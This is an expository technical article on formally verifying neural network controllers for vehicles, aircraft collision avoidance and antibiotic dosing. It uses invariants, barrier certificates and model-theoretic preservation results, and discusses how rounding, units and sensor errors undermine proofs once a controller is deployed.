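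Finding a suitable formula is usually the hard part. The approach controller's upper bound was easy to guess, but an aircraft has many more variables, and the right condition may link all of them. Checking a candidate is decidable whenever the plant and the network can be described in real arithmetic, but some systems avoid the target for ever without having an invariant definable in real arithmetic that proves it. To see why, suppose that every map of the real plane that misses its target had such an invariant, containing the start but not the target. Then we could decide reachability by running two searches side by side. One applies the map repeatedly and stops if it reaches the target. The other goes through all formulas and uses Tarski's procedure to test whether each defines such an invariant. One of the two would always stop, which is impossible because reachability is undecidable.

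### Borrowing the proof from control theory

Control theorists have already proved many manoeuvres safe, and their proofs contain invariants. Teuber and colleagues reuse such proofs for neural networks with their method, VerSAILLE. Their running example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration between full braking and some maximum.

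VerSAILLE begins with a control envelope, a rule that allows certain actions in each state without choosing among them. The car may always brake fully, but it may hold its speed or choose another acceleration only if certain conditions on distance and speed are met. A proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X then shows that a car that stays within the envelope never hits the one in front. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which adds formulas of the form [α]ψ to first-order logic. Such a formula is true in a state when ψ is true after every run of the program α from that state. The program can contain loops and differential equations, so the proof covers any number of decisions and the motion between them.

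Next, a tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a monitor formula, Monitor(x, u), which is true only if the envelope allows action u in state x. Engineers normally evaluate such formulas while a system is running. VerSAILLE uses the monitor before deployment, in a query about the network g:

Inv(x) ∧ ¬Monitor(x, g(x))

A solution would be a state in the invariant where the network chooses an action that the envelope doesn't allow. If a sound verifier reports that there is no solution, a theorem of Teuber and colleagues guarantees that the car with this network is as safe as the envelope for unlimited time. The theorem turns a closed-loop problem into an open-loop query, which neural network verifiers handle well.

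The method also works for the approach controller. Let the envelope allow any movement m with 0 ≤ m ≤ d − 2. Starting between 2 and 100 metres, the next distance d − m is at least 2 and at most d, so the vehicle stays within the invariant. This argument doesn't involve F at all. What remains is a sentence about the network:

∀d (2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 → 0 ≤ F(d) ∧ F(d) ≤ d − 2)

It is true because F(d) = 0.5d − 1 on this range, which is half of d − 2. After retraining, we would have to check this sentence again, but not the argument about the envelope. A poorly chosen envelope can also make the check fail for a harmless network, such as one that stops the vehicle 1.5 metres from the obstacle without hitting it.

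For real vehicles, the query usually contains products of variables, which most network verifiers don't support. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, that splits the query into linear ones and then checks each apparent counterexample against the original conditions. They applied it to the VCAS networks, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the networks as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes of the ACAS X family. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 6 hidden layers of 45 units, or 270 ReLUs.

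| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
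| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb and advises a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The two safe results prove safety for unlimited time, but only for intruders in level flight, and they leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". When Teuber and colleagues also allowed intruders to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

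They also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in random wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) later applied the approach to driving straight ahead on a highway, with reaction time and braking power that may vary within bounds.

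The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270 ReLUs. Benchmark image classifiers are far larger, but a query about one typically covers only tiny changes to a single picture, while a VerSAILLE query covers every state in the invariant.

### Barrier certificates

When no proven envelope exists, a computer can search for an invariant. One popular way is to look for a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, state three conditions for systems that move in steps, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1:

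1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. B(step(x)) ≤ λ · B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe.

Together, these conditions make the set of states with B(x) ≤ 0 an inductive invariant. The second condition implies that no state in this set is unsafe. The third condition then applies, and since λ · B(x) is at most 0, the next state is also in the set.

For the approach controller, we can count every distance below 2 metres as unsafe and take B(d) = 2 − d. The state space has to end at 100 metres. From 2 to 100 metres, the next distance is 0.5d + 1, so

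B(step(d)) = 2 − (0.5d + 1) = 0.5 · (2 − d) = 0.5 · B(d),

and the third condition is met with λ = 0.5. With λ = 1, it would fail. B would then never be allowed to increase, which means that the vehicle could not approach the obstacle at all. A smaller λ lets B rise towards 0 without crossing it.

For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. In a common procedure, a verifier looks for states that violate one of the conditions, the training procedure adds them to its examples, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds none. The verifier can be a bottleneck, because most methods rely on general-purpose logic solvers, which *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports scale poorly to deep networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and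 colleagues, 2026) builds the verification into the training. Its loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, accounts for whole sets of states and not just sampled ones, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

A certificate applies only to the unsafe set it was made for. If somebody parks a machine in the middle of a mine road, some states that used to be safe become unsafe, and the second condition can fail. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate by drawing a box around the new obstacle and adjusting B inside it. They change the controller there only if this is not enough. They then check that no run can cross the edge of the box in a way that breaks the guarantee. The method restored safety in all their tests, which covered four systems with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired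 controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average.

Some certificates about behaviour over time do not yield an invariant. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables, together with a proof of contraction, meaning that any two runs get closer to each other over time. The approach controller contracts between 2 and 100 metres, because the difference between any two distances in that range halves at every step. A controller whose next distance was 0.5d − 10 would also contract, but it would drive a vehicle from 10 metres to −5. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that their definition does not require runs to stay inside the region where the proof applies, so safety for unlimited time needs a separate argument.

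### Dosing an antibiotic

The antibiotic vancomycin has a narrow margin between a dose that is too small to treat the infection and one that can damage the kidneys. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that, in their model of the body, the doses never raise the concentration above a safe limit C, however long the treatment lasts.

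In the model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as k times the dose, where k depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. If f(c) is the dose the network chooses at concentration c, the sentence to verify is

∀c (0 ≤ c ∧ c ≤ C → c + k · f(c) ≤ C).

This is linear once the patient's constants are fixed, so the verifier Marabou can check it. The exact value of k involves exponentials and may be irrational, so Sirman and colleagues use rational upper and lower bounds instead. The check covers every combination of the other four inputs within set clinical ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89.

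The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of doses, which they carried out in the proof assistant Rocq. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the time of the next dose, when the concentration is c. The interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so all earlier doses have peaked by then and their contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most k · f(c). The total therefore stays at or below c + k · f(c), and so below C, until the following dose. This argument covers every moment, unlike the aircraft proof, which relies on tests once a second.

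Rocq takes Marabou's result as an axiom, so an error in Marabou would invalidate the theorem without anyone noticing. The theorem's total also counts only the controller's own doses and omits any drug already in the blood at the start, even though that drug affects the choice of the first dose. The amount of that drug only declines, so the same induction should work with it included.

Sirman and colleagues simulated the patients with a model that treats the whole body as one well-mixed container. They chose this model because it is simple enough to verify. They did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. The verified sentence sets only an upper limit on the dose, so a network that prescribed almost nothing would also satisfy it.

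## When truth in one structure carries over to another

A verifier's positive answer concerns one structure, C (for "checked"). We can describe the vehicle on the road by another structure, D (for "deployed"). Its domain contains the distances that really occur, and its function step gives the distances that really follow. Nobody can write D down in full, but if we know how it is related to C, we can often work out which sentences true in C must also be true in D.

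### The same structure in other units

Isomorphism is the closest relation between two structures. C and D are isomorphic when some function h pairs each object of C with a different object of D, leaves no object of D unpaired, and preserves the interpretation of every symbol. For Unsafe, this means that x is unsafe in C exactly when h(x) is unsafe in D. For step, it means that applying step in C and then h gives the same object as applying h and then step in D.

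Suppose C measures distances in metres and D in hundreds of metres. Then h(d) = d/100. In C, step takes 10 to 6, so in D it must take 0.1 to 0.06. h also preserves addition and order. If the signature has a constant symbol for the upper bound of the range, and C interprets it as 100, D must interpret it as 1.

Every sentence has the same truth value in two isomorphic structures. Atomic formulas agree because h matches the symbols, and "not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of their parts. The quantifiers agree because h reaches every object in D, so D has no extra object that could be a counterexample or a witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *First-order Model Theory* states more generally that isomorphic structures share all model-theoretic properties. A change of units is therefore harmless if we convert everything, unlike in the earlier rescaling example,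 where we converted only the network.

Two structures can also agree on all sentences without being isomorphic. Tarski's work on real arithmetic implies, for example, that the same sentences about addition, multiplication and order are true in the real numbers and in the real algebraic numbers (the real roots of nonzero polynomials with whole-number coefficients). The two structures are not isomorphic, because the algebraic numbers are countable and the reals are not. But F is definable in real arithmetic, so every sentence about the approach controller has the same truth value whether distances range over all real numbers or only the algebraic ones.

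### Moving to a smaller domain

D is a substructure of C when D's domain is a subset of C's and every symbol has the same interpretation as in C, restricted to D's domain. Because D is itself a structure, its domain must be closed under C's functions.

If the signature contains only <, Unsafe and step, the distances from 2 to 100 metres form a substructure of the reals, because step never takes a distance out of that range. They no longer form a substructure if we add + to the signature, because sums can exceed 100. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, the signature has symbols for 0, plus, minus and times, and the smallest substructure of the reals that contains 1 is the set of integers. Adding a symbol for 1/x makes it the set of rational numbers.

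A universal sentence that is true in a structure is also true in every substructure. Let D be a substructure of C, and let φ be ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ ψ, where ψ has no quantifiers. Suppose φ is true in C, and take any n objects from D's domain. They are also in C's domain, so ψ is true of them in C. D's functions and relations are those of C restricted to D's domain, so for these objects every term has the same value in D as in C, and every atomic formula has the same truth value. The same is true of any combination of atomic formulas with "not", "and" and "or", so ψ is true of the chosen objects in D. Since they were arbitrary, φ is true in D.

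This gives another way to see why an inductive invariant works. Kruckman (2025), in *Math 509 Lecture Notes*, proves that the smallest substructure containing given objects consists of everything obtained by applying terms to those objects. With step as the only function symbol, the terms are x, step(x), step(step(x)) and so on, so the smallest substructure containing 100 is the run 100, 51, 26.5, 14.25, … The sentence ∀x ¬Unsafe(x) is true in the structure with domain 2 to 100 metres, so it is also true in every run that starts in that range, even though no formula of real arithmetic can define such a run.

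The smaller domain must also be closed under step. Suppose the vehicle can only stop at whole metres. From 5 metres the next distance should be 3.5, so the whole numbers are not closed under step. If the hardware rounds 3.5 to 3, step has a new interpretation in D, and the proof above doesn't apply. The proof does apply to the numbers with finitely many binary digits, such as 6.75. Halving such a number, multiplying it by 1.5 or adding a whole number gives another of the same kind, so this domain is closed under step. A chip with unlimited memory could therefore run the approach controller without rounding, and every universal sentence we had checked over the reals would be true of it.

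### Why universal sentences are special

Jerzy Łoś and Alfred Tarski proved the converse in 1954–55. By the Łoś–Tarski theorem, if a first-order sentence that is true in a structure is always true in its substructures too, then the sentence is equivalent to a universal sentence.

The proof is short given the compactness theorem, which implies that if an infinite set of sentences entails something, some finite subset does too. Suppose that whenever φ is true in a structure, it is also true in every substructure, and let U be the set of all universal sentences that φ entails. We want to show that U entails φ. Take any structure A in which all of U is true, name each of its objects, and list every atomic sentence about the named objects that is true in A and the negation of every one that is false.

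If some structure satisfies both this list and φ, it contains a copy of A as a substructure, so φ is true in A. If no structure does, then by compactness finitely many items on the list contradict φ, so φ entails that no objects are related as those items describe. That is a universal sentence, so it belongs to U and is true in A. But the named objects in A are related in this way, which is a contradiction. U therefore entails φ, and by compactness so do finitely many members of U. Joined by "and", they amount to one universal sentence equivalent to φ. Kruckman proves a more general theorem by a similar argument, and *A Generalization of the Łoś-Tarski Preservation Theorem* (2016) states a version restricted to structures that satisfy some fixed background axioms.

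Engineers who want a guarantee that survives every restriction of the domain therefore lose nothing by writing a universal sentence. The converse, that every first-order sentence preserved under substructures is equivalent to a universal one, holds only if infinite structures are allowed. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes conjectured in 1958 that it would also hold for finite structures alone, but William Tait disproved this a year later, as Gurevich (2023) recounts in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory*. The finite case is the realistic one because computers have finitely many states. Safety arguments still work there, since they rely only on universal sentences staying true in substructures, which is provable for structures of any size.

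Sentences of the form "for all, there is" have no such protection. Consider

∀d (0 < d → ∃u (0 < u ∧ u < d)).

The sentence ∀d (0 < d → ∃u (0 < u ∧ u < d)) means that a vehicle d metres from an obstacle can move forward some distance u and still stop short of contact. It is true in the reals, where half of d is always a suitable u. The integers are a substructure of the reals for the symbols 0, + and <, but the sentence is false there, since no integer lies strictly between 0 and 1. Restricting d to the integers can't make the sentence false, but restricting u can, because it removes witnesses such as one half for d = 1.

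We can make the sentence universal by naming the witness. With a function symbol half, it becomes

∀d (0 < d → 0 < half(d) ∧ half(d) < d).

This sentence stays true in every substructure, but the integers are no longer a substructure because they are not closed under half. A controller is a function of the same kind, since it assigns an action to each state. A sentence about what a particular controller does is therefore easier to transfer than a sentence asserting that some safe action exists, which can become false when the hardware offers fewer actions.

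### Moving to a larger domain

Let C now have the distances from 0 to 100 metres as its domain, with the symbols 0, < and step. The sentence

∀d (0 ≤ d → 0 ≤ step(d))

is true in C. If D has all real numbers as its domain, C is a substructure of D, but the sentence is false in D, because the vehicle overshoots the obstacle from any distance above 134 metres.

A sentence that includes the limit, as the basic safety sentence does with d ≤ 100, stays true in D but doesn't apply to a vehicle at 140 metres.

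For existential sentences the directions are reversed, because the negation of a universal sentence is equivalent to an existential one. If a verifier finds a starting distance that leads to a collision, that distance is still a counterexample in every extension of the structure. Proofs of safety carry over to smaller domains instead.

### The same distances, different movements

D can have the same domain as C and still differ in what a symbol stands for. Suppose the vehicle moves k times the distance that the controller commands. The next distance is then d − k · F(d), which between 2 and 100 metres equals

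2 + (1 − k/2) · (d − 2).

Each step thus multiplies the vehicle's distance from the 2-metre mark by 1 − k/2. In C, k is 1 and the factor is 0.5. For any k between 0 and 2, the factor is between 0 and 1, so no step takes the vehicle out of the range 2 ≤ d ≤ 100. For k = 2.5, the factor is −0.25. From 20 metres, the controller commands a move of 9 metres, but the vehicle would travel 22.5, so it hits the obstacle.

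Just above k = 2, the invariant fails but the vehicle remains safe. The largest command in the range is 49 metres, given at a distance of 100 metres, so contact requires 49k ≥ 100, or k of at least about 2.04. With k = 2.03, a vehicle that starts at 100 metres ends up 0.53 metres from the obstacle and stays there, because F is 0 at such distances. If a sentence becomes false in D, the old proof no longer works, but a collision does not necessarily follow.

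Neither structure is a substructure of the other, so the preservation theorem does not apply. Sentences that don't contain step keep their truth values, since everything they depend on is unchanged. For example, the sentence that F(d) is at most d − 2 throughout the range is true for both k = 1 and k = 2.5, so facts about the network alone can't rule out the collision.

A moving obstacle is harder to detect. Suppose it approaches at a constant v metres per step, so the next distance is d − F(d) − v. The controller never commands a backward movement, so the distance shrinks by at least v in every step, and the vehicle and obstacle touch after at most d/v steps, however small v is. With v = 0.1 and a starting distance of 100 metres, the distance falls below 2 metres at the ninth step. The vehicle then stands still while the obstacle covers the remaining distance, and they touch at the twenty-ninth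 step.

The basic safety sentence contains only numbers, arithmetic, order and F. None of these changes when the obstacle starts to move, so the sentence stays true. We need a new symbol, for the obstacle's speed, to describe the difference. In Kruckman's terminology, the structures for a stationary and a moving obstacle have the same reduct, meaning that they become identical once we drop the new symbol. Every sentence without that symbol has the same truth value in both structures, so checking more sentences in the old signature would not have revealed the difference.

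If the obstacle's speed varies, the current distance doesn't even determine the next one, and no function step on distances can describe the motion.

### A margin in the sentence

One remedy is to verify a stronger sentence than we need. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) define the δ-strengthening of a sentence. They first rewrite the sentence so that it combines conditions of the form t ≥ 0 or t > 0 using only "and", "or" and quantifiers over bounded ranges. They then replace the 0 in each condition with a positive number δ, which gives a sentence that implies the original.

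Replacing each condition t ≥ 0 with t ≥ δ also protects against small differences between structures. Suppose D has the same domain and quantifier bounds as C, and each term t is at most δ lower in D than in C. Then wherever t ≥ δ in C, t ≥ 0 in D. Because the sentence contains no "not", making more of its conditions true cannot make it false. So if the strengthened sentence is true in C, the original is true in D.

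From 2 to 100 metres, the approach controller's next distance is always at least 2, so the sentence

∀d (2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 → d − F(d) ≥ 2)

is true. It follows that one step can't take the vehicle past the obstacle as long as the real next distance is at most 2 metres less than the calculated one. Gao and colleagues also define a robust sentence, but every true sentence counts as robust by their definition, so for our purpose we have to check the strengthened sentence itself.

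The drawback is that a single margin has to cover the worst case everywhere. If the vehicle moves k times the commanded distance, the shortfall is largest at 100 metres, where it is 49 · (k − 1). A margin of 2 metres covers the shortfall only for k up to about 1.04, although the vehicle is safe for k up to about 2.04.

A margin that covers the error in one step is also used up over many steps. If each step brings the vehicle up to a centimetre closer than calculated, the distance after n steps is at least 2 − 0.01n metres, which rules out contact for 199 steps but not for ever. Repairing this requires a different controller. With the current one, the vehicle either stands still or moves closer at the near end of any range of positive distances, so no choice of invariant leaves room for error. The function H(d) = 0.5d − 1, without ReLU, makes the vehicle back away when it is less than 2 metres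 from the obstacle. With H, the next distance is 0.5d + 1 − v, and the range from 1 to 100 metres is an invariant for every v from 0 to 0.5.

Similar results exist for formulas about whole runs. *EvTL* (2022) derives the general principle for its own temporal logic: if a system satisfies a formula by a margin greater than its distance from another system, the other system satisfies the formula too. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) calculates how much a formula must be relaxed to hold for a run that is δ-close to one satisfying the original. In one of its examples, the condition a + 10b ≥ 3 becomes a + 10b ≥ 3 − 22δ. With δ = 0.1, the bound falls from 3 to 0.8, so a condition with large coefficients can require a large margin even when the two runs are close.

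### Quantifying over what is unknown

If we don't know k, we can put it into the sentence as a variable:

∀k ∀d (0 ≤ k ∧ k ≤ 2 ∧ 2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 → 2 ≤ d − k · F(d) ∧ d − k · F(d) ≤ 100)

This sentence is true. It covers vehicles for which k changes from step to step, because each step preserves the range whatever k is at the time. But it multiplies k by F(d), which most network verifiers don't support. Here we can avoid the product by quantifying over the actual movement m:

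∀d ∀m (2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 ∧ 0 ≤ m ∧ m ≤ 2F(d) → 2 ≤ d − m ∧ d − m ≤ 100)

Sensor errors work the same way. Suppose the controller receives d + e instead of d, where the error e is at most half a metre in either direction. Then

∀d ∀e (1.5 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 99.5 ∧ −0.5 ≤ e ∧ e ≤ 0.5 → 1.5 ≤ d − F(d + e) ∧ d − F(d + e) ≤ 99.5)

is also true, so the vehicle never comes closer than 1.5 metres, even if the error is different at every step. An error of half a metre in sensing costs half a metre of distance once, whereas an obstacle that creeps forward a centimetre per step eventually causes a collision. We can see the second problem by quantifying over v. However small the permitted speeds are, no set of positive distances is an invariant for all of them.

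These sentences work because they allow more than the real vehicle does. With the relation symbol Next for possible successors, the condition that no step leaves the invariant becomes

∀d ∀d′ (Inv(d) ∧ Next(d, d′) → Inv(d′)).

Suppose this sentence is true in C, Inv is the same in C and D, and every pair in Next in D is also in Next in C. Then any counterexample in D would also be a counterexample in C, so the sentence is true in D. Control engineers call this kind of relation between systems a conformance relation. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) says the purpose of such relations is to transfer properties verified on a model to a target system whose behaviour is only partly known. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) requires the model's reachable outputs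 to include all of the target's. It proves that connecting conformant parts in series preserves this property, so engineers can examine, say, a sensor and a motor separately.

Allowing a range of values makes the analysis conservative, because the sentence has to be true for the worst combination of permitted values, including combinations that never occur. If we allow k up to 2.5 to be on the safe side, the sentence becomes false, even if the real vehicle has a k of 1.1. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require that a system stay out of its failure states up to a time limit, for every course of sensing errors and disturbances within given bounds. They point out that one can always choose bounds wide enough for every error that occurs in deployment, but that this makes the analysis more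 conservative. When a controller is too complicated to analyse exactly, they calculate a range that contains all its possible outputs under the permitted errors and allow the whole range, much as we did with m. This keeps the guarantee valid but makes it harder to obtain.

### Proof from axioms

The most general remedy replaces truth in one structure by entailment. We write down a few axioms that D should satisfy and prove the safety sentence from them. For the approach controller, two are enough, together with the usual laws of addition and order:

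- Controller axiom: ∀d (2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 → F(d) ≤ d − 2)
- Plant axiom: ∀d (2 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 → d − F(d) ≤ step(d) ∧ step(d) ≤ d)

Under the plant axiom, the vehicle never moves further than commanded and never rolls back, so step(d) is at least 2 and at most d, by the same argument as for the control envelope. The range is therefore an invariant in every structure that satisfies the axioms, whether its distances are real numbers, rational numbers or whole centimetres, and whichever network computes F.

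Axioms strong enough to entail safety may be false of a safe vehicle. A vehicle with k = 1.5, for example, is safe but violates the plant axiom. If we weaken that axiom so that the vehicle may move up to three times the commanded distance, the axioms no longer entail the safety sentence, because the structure with k = 2.5 satisfies them and has a collision. A verifier can check the controller axiom given the network's weights, but the weights don't determine whether the plant axiom is true, because it describes how the wheels behave on the road.

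VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, divides the work in the same way. The proof in their car-following example assumes that the car in front moves at constant speed, so it does not cover a front car that brakes.

The table compares the three remedies for vehicles that start between 2 and 100 metres from the obstacle.

| Deployed vehicle | Margin of 2 metres, one step | Any movement from 0 to 2F(d) | The two axioms | What happens |
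|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | covered | covered | covered | no contact |
| k = 1.03 | covered | covered | not covered | no contact |
| k = 1.5 | not covered | covered | not covered | no contact |
| k = 2.03 | not covered | not covered | not covered | no contact |
| k = 2.5 | not covered | not covered | not covered | contact from 10 metres or more |
| obstacle approaches 1 cm per step | covered | not covered | not covered | contact eventually |

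Each remedy assumes that the deployed vehicle belongs to the class that remedy covers, and no calculation with F can show which row of the table describes a given vehicle. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) took a controller designed for a simulator without randomness and ran it in a simulator where the robot moved partly at random. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

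## Where deployed systems depart from the checked structure

A verified controller can fail even though its proof is correct, because the real vehicle may not match the structure in the proof. Engineers have verified ordinary software for much longer than neural networks, and its bugs show where such mismatches tend to occur. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were where proved code meets unproved code, such as the routines that exchange messages and files with the operating system. A learned controller has similar interfaces with the chip that runs it, the code that prepares its inputs, its sensors and the road.

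### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in the 32-bit format that most networks use) and rounds the result of every operation. The order of additions therefore matters. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. The universal sentence

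∀x ∀y ∀z ((x + y) + z = x + (y + z))

is thus true in the real numbers and false in the machine's. Since a universal sentence that is true in a structure stays true in every substructure, the machine numbers are not a substructure of the reals, and a proof about exact arithmetic doesn't automatically carry over to them.

This problem does not show up in the approach controller, because its simple weights require no rounding between 2 and 100 metres, even in floating point. A trained weight like 0.49817 would require rounding, but the error in a movement of 49 metres would be only a few micrometres, far less than the 2-metre margin.

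Rounding is more dangerous when a sentence is true by only a small margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied image classifiers that a verifier had proved robust by a very small margin. They found altered images, within the range the proof covered, that the running classifier still put in a different class. They found such images for all five standard implementations they tried, on CPUs and GPUs.

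Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this only guarantees correct bounds on the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. The computer in the vehicle may add the same numbers in a different order or at a different precision. They tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, and none was sound for deployed networks. They had designed the test networks to expose the gap, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary trained networks have this problem. The gap matters most to a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier approved it.

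Developers often don't know the order in which a deployed network's operations run. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists several reasons. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the software that runs a network chooses among several algorithms for the same layer and may merge layers to save time. The standard ONNX file records none of this. The effects can be much larger than a change in the last digit. In one study the paper cites, the same training run on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9%. In another, covering the whole chain from camera to classification, the difference was 6%.

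One remedy is to fix the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule in the vehicle and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then sound. This reduces speed, because much parallel hardware gains its speed by leaving the order open.

Another approach is to leave the order of addition open and add a margin. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the total rounding error in adding n numbers, in any order, to at most about (n − 1) · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. A verifier can add this amount to its bounds in each layer. This widens the bounds only slightly for a network with moderate weights, but if the weights are enormous and nearly cancel, the bounds become so wide that the proof rightly fails.

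Whole numbers avoid the issue, because adding them in any order gives the same result as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the chip can store. Suppose the approach controller works in whole centimetres and the vehicle is n centimetres from the 2-metre mark. The vehicle moves half of n, rounded to a whole number. Even rounded up, this is never more than n, so the vehicle never crosses the mark. Verifiers for networks that use whole numbers, called quantised networks, use integer programming or solvers that work on individual bits. However, a quantised network computes a different function from the original network, so engineers have to verify it separately.

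In principle, one could also verify the program code that runs the network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* reports that general software verifiers struggle with code of this size, and that automated testing currently finds more faults, though testing can't prove there are none.

### From metres to network inputs

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the difficulty of connecting real-world quantities with a network's bare numbers the embedding gap. Mixing up units, as in the earlier rescaling example, can also make a query too weak. If an engineer enters the range 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, thinking the approach controller's input is in hundreds of metres rather than metres, the verifier checks only the last metre before the obstacle. This controller never moves there, so the verifier reports that the sentence is true.

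Inputs that aren't quantities cause a milder problem. If a switch has the settings "no" and "yes", coded as 0 and 1, checking the two values separately multiplies the number of cases, so engineers usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. A proof over the interval still holds for both settings, but a counterexample may depend on a value such as 0.005, which the switch can't produce.

*Vehicle* is a language designed to close the gap. Engineers write the requirement in real units, together with the conversion into network inputs, and a compiler derives the query. Its main example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At every step the controller receives the current and the previous sensor reading and changes the car's sideways velocity by an amount c. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 metre per step from one step to the next, and each reading is off by at most 0.25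 metres. The requirement for the network is that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre line,

|c + 2 · current reading − previous reading| < 1.25.

Why this keeps the car on the road takes only a little algebra. If the controller did nothing and the wind stayed the same, the car would repeat its last sideways movement. Its next position is therefore

p + (p − p′) + c + w,

where p is the current position, p′ the previous one and w the shift in the wind. Let r be the expression between the bars above, so that |r| < 1.25, and let e and e′ be the errors in the current and the previous reading. Then c = r − 2(p + e) + (p′ + e′). When we substitute this, both positions cancel and leave

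r + w − 2e + e′.

This position is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road. If the sensor error could reach 0.3 metres, the network's share would have to fall from 1.25 to 1.1 to keep the total at 3.

The program converts each reading x from metres into (x + 4)/8 before giving it to the network. The compiler therefore converts the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres into 0.09375 to 0.90625 and passes the query to the verifier Marabou. It converts any counterexample Marabou finds back into metres. Vehicle's developers have a machine-checked proof that the translation into queries is correct. The proof about the car itself is an induction in the proof assistant Agda, which compares a fingerprint of the network file with the one that Marabou checked. If somebody retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new file.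 Vehicle still treats the network's arithmetic as exact, and its developers describe dropping this assumption as an open problem.

### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose the approach controller's sensor reads b metres too far. As long as the reading is between 2 and 100 metres, the next distance is

d − F(d + b) = 0.5d + 1 − 0.5b,

and the vehicle approaches a point 2 − b metres from the obstacle. With b = 2, the distance halves at every step and never reaches 0. But a vehicle that starts at 98 metres is less than a centimetre away after 14 steps, so a bumper that sticks out a centimetre past the sensor would touch the obstacle. With b = 3, a vehicle at 2 metres moves to 0.5 metres and then 0.25 metres past the obstacle. From 97 metres, contact takes seven steps.

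F never decreases as the distance grows, so a reading that is too far by less than 2 metres moves the vehicle no farther than one that is too far by exactly 2. The vehicle therefore also avoids contact when the error varies from step to step, as long as it never exceeds 2 metres. A single larger error can cause a collision. If the sensor reads 6 metres when the true distance is 2, the vehicle moves 2 metres and hits the obstacle.

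A sentence that quantifies over all errors up to some bound handles this, but somebody has to supply the bound. Lin and colleagues took theirs from tests of a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors remain within bounds that cover 99.68% of its errors on the test images. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the worst errors could make the same controller steer the aircraft off the runway. The proof also let them compare controller settings, and some of the others tolerated the larger errors.

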